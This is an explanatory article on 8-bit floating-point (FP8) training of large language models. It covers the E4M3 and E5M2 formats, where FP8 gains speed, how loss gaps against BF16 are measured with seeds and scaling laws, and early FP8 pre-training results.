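# Does 8-bit floating-point training preserve the quality of large language models? The evidence for E4M3 and E5M2 across model sizes

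## What is 8-bit floating-point training?

8-bit floating-point (FP8) training is a way of training neural networks in which the computer does most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because they are expensive to train. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), took 30.84 million processor-hours (Or, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *TorchAO*). Shorter numbers mean less data to move, and a chip needs fewer transistors and less energy to multiply them.

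8-bit numbers are also imprecise. Eight bits can form only 256 patterns, so rounding to the nearest available value changes almost every number in the calculation, often by several per cent. A number too small for the format becomes zero, and one too large becomes the format's maximum. Developers worry that these errors add up over a long training run, making the finished model worse than if it had been trained in 16-bit, or causing the run to collapse before it finishes.

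Training in 8-bit floating point predates today's language models. In 2018, when the common view was that training needed at least 16 bits, Wang, Choi and colleagues trained image and speech networks with 8-bit inputs to nearly all their matrix multiplications (*Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers*). Mellempudi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) also trained machine translation networks, including one of about 200 million parameters that used the transformer design now shared by language models (*Mixed Precision Training With 8-bit Floating Point*). Both teams used a single 8-bit format. Engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed the current pair, E4M3 and E5M2, in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). A year later the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs, made the pair a standard in *OCP 8-bit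 Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), which also has authors from AMD, Google and Meta.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits pick a power of two, and the mantissa bits say how far the number lies between that power and the next. For ordinary ("normal") numbers the value is

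value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where S is the sign bit, E and M are the exponent and mantissa fields read as whole numbers, and m is the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a constant, 7 for E4M3 and 15 for E5M2, that makes negative exponents possible.

A binade is the interval from one power of two to the next. The mantissa divides each binade into equal steps: 128 in BF16, 8 in E4M3, and 4 in E5M2. Because the steps grow with the numbers, the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the number being rounded. An extra exponent bit adds binades, which widens the range but doesn't improve accuracy within a binade. In an eight-bit format, that extra bit has to come from the mantissa, so more range means less accuracy.

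| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Worst relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.000006% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.4% |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05% |
| E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.00195 (2⁻⁹) | 6.25% |
| E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.0000153 (2⁻¹⁶) | 12.5% |

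The last column gives half the gap between neighboring values, as a fraction of the power of two at the bottom of their binade. This figure applies only to normal numbers. Near zero, each format has evenly spaced "subnormal" values, where the relative error grows as numbers get smaller, until they round to zero.

BF16 is the baseline for judging 8-bit training. It has the same eight exponent bits as FP32, the 32-bit standard, so converting values between the two rarely puts them out of range. FP16 is more precise but has a much narrower range, so training with it requires extra measures to keep small values from rounding to zero.

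Rounding 0.28 shows the difference between the two 8-bit formats. Between 0.25 and 0.5, E4M3 has eight steps of 0.03125, so 0.28 rounds to 0.28125, an error of under half a per cent. E5M2 has four steps of 0.0625 in the same range. Its nearest values are 0.25 and 0.3125, so 0.28 rounds to 0.25, an error of almost 11%. The E4M3 error is small here because 0.28 happens to be close to a value the format can represent. E4M3 would round 0.265 to 0.25, an error of 5.7%.

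The 2023 standard by Micikevicius and colleagues requires every implementation to offer rounding to the nearest value, with ties going to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is zero. It also requires two modes for handling numbers beyond a format's maximum. The saturating mode returns the format's largest value, so 1,000 becomes 448 in E4M3. The other mode returns infinity in E5M2 and "not a number" in E4M3, which has no infinity.

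### Why E4M3 has no infinities

The usual standard for floating-point numbers, IEEE 754, reserves the highest exponent for infinity and for the "not a number" (NaN) codes that mark an invalid result. This removes little of the range in a format with many exponents, but E4M3 has only sixteen exponent patterns, and its largest value under the IEEE rules would be 240. Micikevicius and colleagues therefore dropped the infinities and kept a single mantissa pattern for NaN. This added seven magnitudes, from 256 to 448 in steps of 32, which nearly doubled the maximum and extended the range from 17 to 18 binades (powers of two).

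E4M3 could represent one more value, 480, if it had only one code for zero and one for NaN instead of a positive and a negative version of each. Its designers kept both versions because existing software relies on that symmetry, for example to sort floating-point numbers with integer operations, and they judged that the extra value was not worth losing it.

The same trade-off would have given E5M2 only three more magnitudes, adding one binade to its existing 32, so E5M2 follows the IEEE conventions throughout. It is in effect FP16 with eight of the ten mantissa bits removed, which makes conversion between the two simple.

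Micikevicius and colleagues originally recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. Weights are the network's parameters, activations are the values that pass forward through it, and gradients are the values that pass back through it and determine the direction in which each weight is adjusted. NVIDIA's *FP8 Current Scaling*, part of the manual for its Transformer Engine library, explains that weights and activations need more precision, while gradients tolerate rounding better but need a wider range. The library still uses this split by default, although several later recipes use E4M3 for all three.

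### What happens in one training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pre-training it learns to predict each token from those before it. Its error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these errors, measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, equivalent to guessing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. In a healthy run the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, with some noise. If it rises and does not come back down, the run has diverged.

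Most of the computing in training goes into linear layers. Such a layer takes a matrix X, with one row of activations for each token, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. The operation is a general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. One training step needs three GEMMs for each linear layer, and FP8 training speeds up these three. NVIDIA's introduction to Transformer Engine describes the sequence on an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the company's Hopper generation:

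1. **Forward pass.** The GPU makes FP8 copies of X and W and multiplies them: Y = XWᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Y comes out in a higher precision, usually BF16, and goes on to the next operation.
2. **Activation gradient.** Once the loss is known, the calculation runs backwards through the network. The layer receives G, which says how the loss would respond to a change in each entry of Y. The GPU converts G to FP8 and computes GW. The result, again in higher precision, tells the preceding layer how the loss responds to X.
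3. **Weight gradient.** The GPU multiplies the FP8 copies of G and X to get GᵀX, which says how the loss responds to each weight. This result too comes out in higher precision.
4. **Update.** The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, applies the change to the master weights, normally an FP32 copy. The FP8 weights for the next step are a fresh conversion from that copy.

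Engineers call the three multiplications Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad. Each takes the same amount of arithmetic, so all three must run in FP8 to get the full speedup. If FP8 doubled the speed of two of them and the third stayed in BF16, the three together would run only 1.5 times as fast.

Neither 8-bit format has enough range for the raw values, so before each conversion the software multiplies a whole matrix, or each small block of it, by a scaling factor that brings the largest value near the top of the format's range. The software divides the factor out afterwards, and how the factor is chosen matters a great deal.

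Two places in this sequence need more than 8 bits. One is the summation inside the GEMM. Each entry of Y is a sum of thousands of products, and once the running total is large, a small new term can fall below its last digit and be lost. Wang and colleagues called this "swamping", a term from numerical computing. They demonstrated it by adding random numbers averaging one, with the total kept in a 16-bit format with nine mantissa bits. The total stopped growing after about 4,096 additions. Their remedy was to sum short chunks separately and then add the chunk totals. The more common remedy is to keep the running total in FP32 or a format close to it, and today's FP8 hardware takes 8-bit inputs but sums in a wider format.

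The weight update also needs higher precision. Adding 0.0006 to a weight of 0.28125 in E4M3 has no effect, because the next value up is 0.03125 away and the sum rounds back to 0.28125. The change is also lost in BF16, which has steps of about 0.002 at that size. A thousand such changes in the same direction would leave the weight unchanged in either format, but in FP32 they would add up. This is why 16-bit training already relied on FP32 master weights, long before anyone trained language models in FP8.

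FP8 training is a form of mixed-precision training, which uses low-precision numbers for most of the arithmetic and higher-precision numbers where errors would accumulate. The name "FP8 training" is slightly misleading, because nearly all recipes use FP8 for the linear layers but keep much of the rest in 16 or 32 bits, typically including attention (the step in which tokens exchange information), normalisation and the first and last layers.

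### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large linear layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known mixture-of-experts model trained in FP8. It has 671 billion parameters, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it sends each token to eight selected experts plus one that all tokens share. Parameter counts are not directly comparable between the two designs, because a mixture-of-experts model does far less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size. The experts also split the work into smaller matrix multiplications, which gain less from FP8.

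### Simulated and hardware FP8

Some of the best-known evidence on FP8 quality comes from runs that simulated FP8 and did no 8-bit arithmetic. In simulated FP8, the software rounds each input of a GEMM to a value that FP8 can represent, converts it back to a 16-bit format, and lets the GPU multiply the 16-bit numbers as usual. Micikevicius and colleagues used this method in 2022 with models of up to 175 billion parameters. They said they chose it because they were studying the number format, which different chips might process differently, and because imitating the arithmetic itself in software would have been far too slow at that size.

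Researchers continued to simulate FP8 after FP8 chips arrived, because new variants of the format tend to be ready before the hardware that supports them. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) studied MXFP8, a standard form of FP8 in which every group of 32 values shares a scaling factor. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support MXFP8 directly, but the main run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, used 3,072 of the older Hopper GPUs and simulated the MXFP8 rounding in BF16.

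A simulation is a fair test of the rounding of inputs, which is the largest source of error. BF16 can represent every E4M3 and E5M2 value exactly, so storing the rounded values in BF16 adds no error. But a simulation leaves out anything else an FP8 chip does differently, most obviously the summation inside the GEMM. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* found that Hopper GPUs keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products, well short of FP32. A simulated run on the same GPUs would not have this problem. A match in simulation is therefore good evidence about the format but weaker evidence about a particular chip. It is no evidence about speed, because the extra conversions make a simulated run slower than plain BF16.

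### What FP8 gains

NVIDIA advertises a peak of 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for FP8 on the H100, twice the 1,979 for BF16. Mishra and colleagues give the same ratio for Blackwell. The specifications for the newest generation show a larger advantage. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 17.5 petaFLOPS per GPU for FP8 training and 4 for BF16, a ratio of more than four.

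In practice, matrix multiplications on Hopper and Blackwell speed up by less than a factor of two, mostly because of the conversions. NVIDIA's *GEMM Speedups Across Precisions* timed the layers of a 5-billion-parameter model on an H200, also a Hopper chip. With the inputs already in FP8, the multiplications ran 1.92 times as fast as in BF16. When the timings included finding scaling factors and converting the inputs, which real training requires, the speedup fell to between 1.41 times, with a separate scaling factor for each small block, and 1.69 times, with a single factor per matrix taken from the record of earlier steps. The speedup also depends on size. On a B300, a Blackwell chip, the same model ran 1.41 to 1.61 times as fast, while NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Transformer-Based Models for Low-Precision Training* gives 1.54 to 1.74 times for a 15-billion-parameter model. For a small enough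 matrix, the conversion can take more time than the faster multiplication saves.

The gain for a whole training run is smaller still, because everything outside the GEMMs takes as long as before. For example, if matrix multiplication takes 70% of the time and becomes 1.6 times as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of about 1.36, though the true share varies with the model and the cluster. The measurements that Or and colleagues collect are consistent with this. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained 1.25 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on eight H100s, or only 1.10 times as fast with a more careful choice of scaling factors. The best figures for larger models were 1.43 times at 70 billion parameters and 1.5 times at 405 billion. All of these are dense models, whose large matrices suit FP8 well.

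Other reports show smaller gains. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports a 7% to 22% saving in total training time, depending on the configuration. For Ling-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports a 15% improvement over BF16 in the share of the hardware's peak speed that the run used. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) tests a purpose-built FP8 recipe on the full DeepSeek-V3 architecture, with the experts spread over 8, 16 and 32 GPUs. The recipe processed 6%, 8% and 16% more tokens per second than BF16, and 3%, 8% and up to 21% more than a conventional block-scaled FP8 recipe. These figures suggest that the conventional recipe was hardly faster than BF16, and perhaps slower with 32 GPUs. The tests may understate what either recipe can do because, unlike a production run, they did not overlap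 computation and communication.

FP8 training may not save much memory, even though FP8 numbers are half the size of BF16 numbers. Activations kept for the backward pass take less space if the software stores them in FP8, as DeepSeek's did. But the FP32 master weights remain, and on Hopper chips the software has to hold a second, transposed FP8 copy of many matrices, because the hardware multiplies FP8 matrices in only one layout. In Or and colleagues' test of an 8-billion-parameter model, peak memory was 47.65 gigabytes in BF16 and 47.77 in FP8.

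## How is a loss of quality measured?

To measure how FP8 affects quality, researchers usually train the same model twice, once in FP8 and once in BF16. The two runs form a matched pair, and the difference between their final losses is the loss gap. This gap is often less than one per cent of the loss, so a careless comparison can easily miss a real gap or produce a false one.

### Nats, percentages and perplexity

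Suppose the BF16 run ends at a loss of 2.000 and the FP8 run at 2.005. The gap is 0.005 nats, or 0.25% of the loss. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises from 7.389 to 7.426, or by 0.5%:

perplexity in FP8 / perplexity in BF16 = exp(ΔL) ≈ 1 + ΔL

where ΔL is the gap in nats. For small gaps, the percentage rise in perplexity is simply 100 times the gap in nats, whatever the loss. The percentage of the loss is less convenient, because it depends on the level: 0.25% is 0.005 nats at a loss of 2 but 0.0075 nats at a loss of 3.

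Papers also differ in the sign they use for a loss of quality. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a negative percentage when the low-precision run did worse than BF16, while *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) uses a positive one.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both runs should start from the same random weights and read the same batches of text in the same order. Some batches are easier to predict than others, and some starting weights lead to better results, but most of the effect of these differences cancels if both runs share them. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured the effect on a Llama model with 124 million parameters. Changing only the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) for the initial weights, or only the seed for the data order, moved the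 loss curve by more than 0.01 nats on average. Three runs that shared both seeds, and whose settings gave the same effective learning rate, stayed within 0.0026 nats of each other.

Differences in software can also distort a comparison between two training runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compared a model trained with 8-bit integers against a BF16 baseline, and the gap between their losses slowly grew. But the 8-bit run used the project's own software and the baseline used PyTorch, so precision may not explain the whole gap.

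The runs also need to finish. The learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps, normally falls towards the end of training, and the loss falls with it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the same model would reach if the schedule ended at that point. Agrusa and colleagues observed a further problem with low precision when they trained models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, on a trillion tokens. The gap to BF16 widened while the learning rate was falling. The ranking of their recipes also took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. FP8 rounds much less coarsely than NVFP4, but an FP8 comparison that stops before the learning rate falls could miss the same effect.

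These measurements are expensive. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) point out in *To FP8 and Back Again* that the only way to know how an FP8 run compares with BF16 is to do the BF16 run as well, which defeats the purpose of using FP8.

### How much does the loss vary by chance?

Even a well-matched pair of runs gives only one sample of the difference in loss, which varies with the random seed. *Loopback Transformer* (2026), which is not about precision, compared a new network design with a standard transformer at 191 million parameters, using three seeds. The new design's loss was 0.0047 nats lower with the first seed, 0.0011 higher with the second and 0.0064 lower with the third, so the second seed alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. The differences varied more widely in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025), where small models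 trained partly in MXFP8 ranged from 0.027 below their BF16 baselines to 0.036 above.

Few teams repeat a pre-training run just to measure the noise. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) did so with small models, and Agrusa and colleagues with larger ones:

| Source | Model and training tokens | Runs | Variation in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
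| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 5 | standard deviation 0.0027 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 191 million, about 4 billion | 2 | difference 0.0090 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million, 0.2 billion | 5 | standard deviation 0.0082 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion (dense) and 30 billion (mixture of experts), 1 trillion | 3 each | largest difference 0.03% to 0.06% of the loss |

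At a loss of 2, the last row is about 0.001 nats. A gap of 0.005 nats would therefore stand out in a run of a trillion tokens, but in a small run it could easily be due to chance. However, the large-model figure comes from only three repeats of a 4-bit recipe, so it may be too low.

Using the same seeds for both runs in a pair may not remove all the random variation between them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent sources of noise would have combined to give about 0.0105. Any small disturbance seems to be enough to change the course of a run, and FP8 rounding is one such disturbance. Repeating the pair with several seeds and averaging the gaps reduces this noise.

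But averages can hide an occasional bad run. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most behaved very consistently, but a few were clear outliers.

### Why overlapping curves prove little

Many papers support FP8 with a plot of two overlapping loss curves, which can rule out divergence or a large gap but not a small one. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models*, for example, describes its FP8 and BF16 curves as "virtually indistinguishable" over 160 billion tokens. When a model is trained from scratch, its loss falls from around 11 nats to about 2. If a plot shows that range over nine centimetres, a gap of 0.005 nats is 0.05 millimetres, which is thinner than the plotted line.

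Plotting the difference itself is better. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* shows the percentage difference from BF16 at steps that both runs logged, and enlarges the last 40 billion tokens, where a lasting gap is easiest to see.

### What a gap costs in training data

Whether 0.005 nats matters depends on what it would cost to win them back. One way to answer is to ask how much more text the FP8 model would have to read to catch up. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted their final losses with a formula, known as a scaling law:

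L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could get below, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Only the last term changes when a model trains for longer. Increasing D by a small fraction lowers the loss by βB/D^β times that fraction, so the extra data needed to make up a gap is

extra fraction ≈ exp(ΔL / (βB/D^β)) − 1

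With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, the data term at a trillion tokens is 410.7 / 2,291 = 0.179 nats. Multiplying by β gives 0.050, the rate at which loss falls per unit increase in the natural log of the token count. A gap of 0.005 nats is a tenth of that, so closing it would take exp(0.1) − 1, or about 10%, more tokens.

The answer is sensitive to the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot, refitted the law and got quite different values. They traced the difference to rounding in the printed β (the original paper's source file has a fuller value, 0.2849) and to the original fitting procedure stopping too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed.

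| Constants | B | β | Extra data for 0.005 nats at 1 trillion tokens | At 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 10% | 24% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 12% | 27% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 17% | 54% |

Making up the same gap takes more extra data in a longer run because each added token lowers the loss by less. Going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.015 nats under the printed constants and 0.007 under the newer ones. The formula is an approximation that gives slightly low results for large gaps, so solving the law exactly gives 60% instead of 54%.

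FP8 saves time overall only if training on the extra data takes less time than the faster arithmetic saves. The 1.25-fold speedup that Or and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model allows up to 25% more data in the same time. At a trillion tokens, that is enough to make up a gap of 0.005 nats under all three sets of constants. At 15 trillion, FP8 roughly breaks even under the printed constants and takes longer under those of Besiroglu and colleagues, which require 54% more data. Even the 1.5-fold speedup that Or and colleagues report for 405 billion parameters would fall slightly short of that. Under the Besiroglu constants, a 1.25-fold speedup offsets a gap of at most 0.007 nats at a trillion tokens and 0.0026 at 15 trillion. The second figure is about one standard deviation of the seed noise in the 50-million-parameter runs above.

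These percentages are rough. The fitted runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is a 30-fold extrapolation, and a current model's data and tokenizer would give different constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and found other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the alternatives gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

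The calculation also assumes that the gap stays the same as training continues, that fresh text is available, and that the developer insists on matching the BF16 loss. Many developers would accept a loss 0.005 nats higher to finish training sooner.

### How precise are benchmark scores?

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so most comparisons also report benchmark scores. These are much noisier. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

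SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. A model that scores 70% on a 500-question test has a standard error of 2 points, and a 95% confidence interval of 4 points either way. For the difference between two such models, treated as independent, the standard error is 2.9 points. The true error can be larger if the questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage. In one of Miller's examples it was three times as large.

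Comparing the two models question by question reduces the error, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time requires 969 questions. But the number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 0.1-point difference at the same rate would require about 870,000 questions. The answers of a matched pair probably agree on more questions than Miller assumed, which would reduce this number, but hardly to the size of an ordinary benchmark.

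A difference of 0.1 points is realistic. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 64 billion tokens in BF16 and in a 4-bit format. The 4-bit model's loss was 0.019 nats higher, almost four times the gap used as an example here, yet its average accuracy over five tasks was only 0.10 points lower. The BF16 model scored higher on all five tasks, by 0.03 to 0.16 points, but none of these differences would be convincing on its own.

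Miller's formula covers only the choice of questions, but training the same model again also changes its scores. In the three repeats by Agrusa and colleagues, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, varied by nearly 3 points. Averages over many tasks vary less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times with different data. Scores on one set of science questions ranged from 73.8 to 75.1, while the ten-task average stayed between 55.5 and 55.7. When repeats would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from how much scores vary among the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a single run.

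Equal benchmark scores are therefore good evidence against serious damage, but weak evidence that two models are equally good. The loss is more sensitive, but it can hide poorer recall of rare facts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small transformers on invented biographies, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times, and then tested what the models remembered. A model trained in NVFP4 had to see a fact 1.32 times as often as an otherwise identical model trained in BF16 to recall it equally well. Its loss was only 0.5% higher, because frequent facts, which both models had learned, dominated the average. For simulated FP8 the factor was 1.11, which is so close to the experiment's detection limit that there may be no effect.

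### Is BF16 a sound baseline?

BF16 training involves rounding too, so a match with BF16 shows only that FP8 adds little further harm. Most developers consider BF16 as good as FP32. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes it as the default for large training runs since 2019, when Kalamkar and colleagues found that it matched FP32 without changing the training settings.

Lee and colleagues found an exception. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, with a popular open-source program and its default settings, changing only the seed and the number format. They stopped each run after 30,000 steps, 5% of the full schedule. In BF16, 18 of 188 runs diverged. None of the 70 runs diverged in TF32, which also has eight exponent bits but three more mantissa bits. If the format made no difference, the probability that all 18 failures would occur in BF16 runs is about 0.3%.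 Lee and colleagues suspect that full-length runs would fail more often, and note that developers of recent models rarely check BF16 against TF32.

The result comes from one small model and one program, and the problem seems to have been confined to the network's first two blocks, since computing them in TF32 prevented the divergence. It does not show that BF16 makes large models worse, but it does affect how to interpret a failed FP8 run. If one BF16 run in ten diverges with the same settings, a single FP8 divergence is weak evidence against FP8, and only repeated runs in both formats can show whether FP8 diverges more often.

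"BF16 training" can also refer to different setups. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two on a 680-million-parameter model, and the one with a higher-precision copy of the weights and a newer optimizer did clearly better. An FP8 run with FP32 master weights could therefore look good against a BF16 baseline that lacked them. If both runs use the same master weights, BF16 is the right baseline for a developer choosing between the two formats, because they would otherwise train in BF16.

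## Do the models match in short training runs?

In runs of up to a few hundred billion tokens, FP8 models are very close to their 16-bit counterparts, but probably not quite equal. In the most precise comparisons, the FP8 loss is about 0.005 nats higher. Many other comparisons report only overlapping curves or benchmark scores, which can neither confirm nor rule out a gap that small.

### The first comparisons

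In 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues trained five models of the GPT-3 design in 16 bits and again in simulated FP8, with the same starting weights and settings. They reported these training perplexities:

| Parameters | 16-bit | FP8 | Gap in nats | Gap allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 19.14 | 19.24 | 0.0052 | 0.0047 to 0.0057 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.62 | 10.66 | 0.0038 | 0.0028 to 0.0047 |
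| 5 billion | 8.94 | 8.98 | 0.0045 | 0.0033 to 0.0056 |
| 22 billion | 7.21 | 7.24 | 0.0042 | 0.0028 to 0.0055 |
| 175 billion | 6.65 | 6.68 | 0.0045 | 0.0030 to 0.0060 |

The last column is there because the published perplexities have only two decimals, so each could be off by up to 0.005. The figures for 175 billion parameters come from 75% of the way through training, because the BF16 run had not finished.

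Micikevicius and colleagues describe the FP8 results as within run-to-run noise, but FP8 did worse than 16 bits at all five sizes, which would happen by chance only one time in 32. Two small models can differ by more than 0.005 nats just because of their seeds, so noise could explain any one gap. However, noise of that size would have scattered the gaps, and a constant gap of 0.0047 nats would fit all five rows. Rounding doesn't explain the results either, because even after allowing for it, every row has a gap of at least 0.0028 nats.

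Micikevicius and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained thirteen image classifiers, three translation networks and two older language models. FP8 did slightly worse on 16 of these 18 networks, and on 21 of all 23 comparisons in the paper. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, FP8 would do worse on at least 21 about once in 30,000 tries.

So FP8 probably made these models slightly worse. The gap is about 0.2% of the loss, whereas repeated trillion-token runs in the tests by Agrusa and colleagues differed by at most 0.06%. Under the scaling laws in the previous section, a run of 100 billion tokens would need only 5% to 6% more text to make up the 0.0045-nat gap, much less than the extra text that FP8's speed usually allows.

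Peng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *FP8-LM*, used real FP8 arithmetic on H100 GPUs rather than simulation. Unlike ordinary FP8 training, their recipe also uses 8 bits for the gradients that GPUs exchange and for part of the optimizer's memory, though it keeps the master weights in 16 bits. They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, in both FP8 and BF16. They found that the loss curves "almost overlap", but published no figures for the difference.

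They did publish benchmark scores for these two sizes, on nine tasks that the models attempted without any worked examples:

| Model | BF16 average | FP8 average | Tasks where FP8 scored lower | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 58.4 | 58.0 | 5 of 9 | OpenBookQA, 36.4 to 34.6 |
| 13 billion parameters | 61.0 | 60.4 | 6 of 9 | OpenBookQA, 40.6 to 36.8 |

The drop of 3.8 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, could be due to chance. The test has only 500 questions, and the FP8 model answered 19 fewer correctly. If the two models' answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points, and the drop is the largest of 18 differences. The averages, like the perplexities from 2022, point to a small loss of quality but don't prove one.

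*FP8-LM* also reports a 175-billion-parameter model, but it was trained on only 40 billion tokens, fewer than one for every four parameters. Peng and colleagues limited the run to reduce costs and carbon emissions, and considered it long enough to evaluate the system's speed and memory use. The run provides very little evidence about the quality of a fully trained model of that size.

A second paper from 2023 can easily give the wrong impression about size. The abstract that Perez, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point*, presented at a workshop speaks of using FP8 to "train and validate" models from 111 million to 70 billion parameters. In fact, they pre-trained none of them:

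| Models | What the team did in FP8 |
|---|---|
| GPT, 111 million to 13 billion parameters | fine-tuned existing models for three classification tasks, and separately ran models already fine-tuned in FP16 |
| Llama 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters | converted existing models and ran them, with no training |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a specific task. Perez and colleagues at the chip company Graphcore compared a slightly different pair of 8-bit formats with an FP16 baseline. When they scaled each matrix by a factor computed from its current values, FP8 fine-tuning matched FP16 at all five GPT sizes. Accuracy differences ranged from −0.3 to +0.5 points, and FP8 scored higher in 8 of the 15 comparisons.

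Using one fixed scaling factor for everything was riskier. At 111 million parameters, setting the factor to any of six consecutive powers of two kept accuracy on one task within 0.5% of the FP16 result. At 13 billion parameters, only two values did, and even with those, changing the random seed could make the run diverge.

### Three seeds at 128 million parameters

None of these early papers repeated an FP8 pre-training run of a language model with several seeds, but *CURVEFP* (Qiao, 2026) did so while testing a new 8-bit format. Qiao trained a 128-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens in BF16, ordinary FP8 and the new format, using three seeds for each. The ordinary FP8 runs used E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. For each seed, the runs in all three formats had the same starting weights and data order. None of the nine runs diverged.

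Qiao also tested each finished model twice, first with the arithmetic used in its training and then in BF16. This separates gaps that may come from worse weights produced by FP8 training from those that may come from rounding during the test.

| Trained in | Tested in | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation over seeds | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 22.490 | 0.020 | |
| FP8 | FP8 | 22.616 | 0.013 | 0.0056 |
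| FP8 | BF16 | 22.541 | 0.018 | 0.0023 |

When the FP8 models ran in FP8, the gap was about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 60% of the gap disappeared when the same models ran in BF16. The remaining 0.0023 nats comes from the effect of FP8 training on the weights. This remainder is about three times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference but not conclusive with only three seeds.

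This helps to explain the 2022 results. The perplexities that Micikevicius and colleagues published are training losses, so they include the rounding in the forward pass, as Qiao's FP8 tests do. Their smallest model had nearly the same number of parameters as Qiao's and nearly the same gap, 0.0052 nats against 0.0056. If larger models behave the same way, running the finished models in BF16 would also have removed much of the gap in the 2022 table. Any comparison of training-loss curves will likewise tend to make FP8 training look slightly worse than it is.

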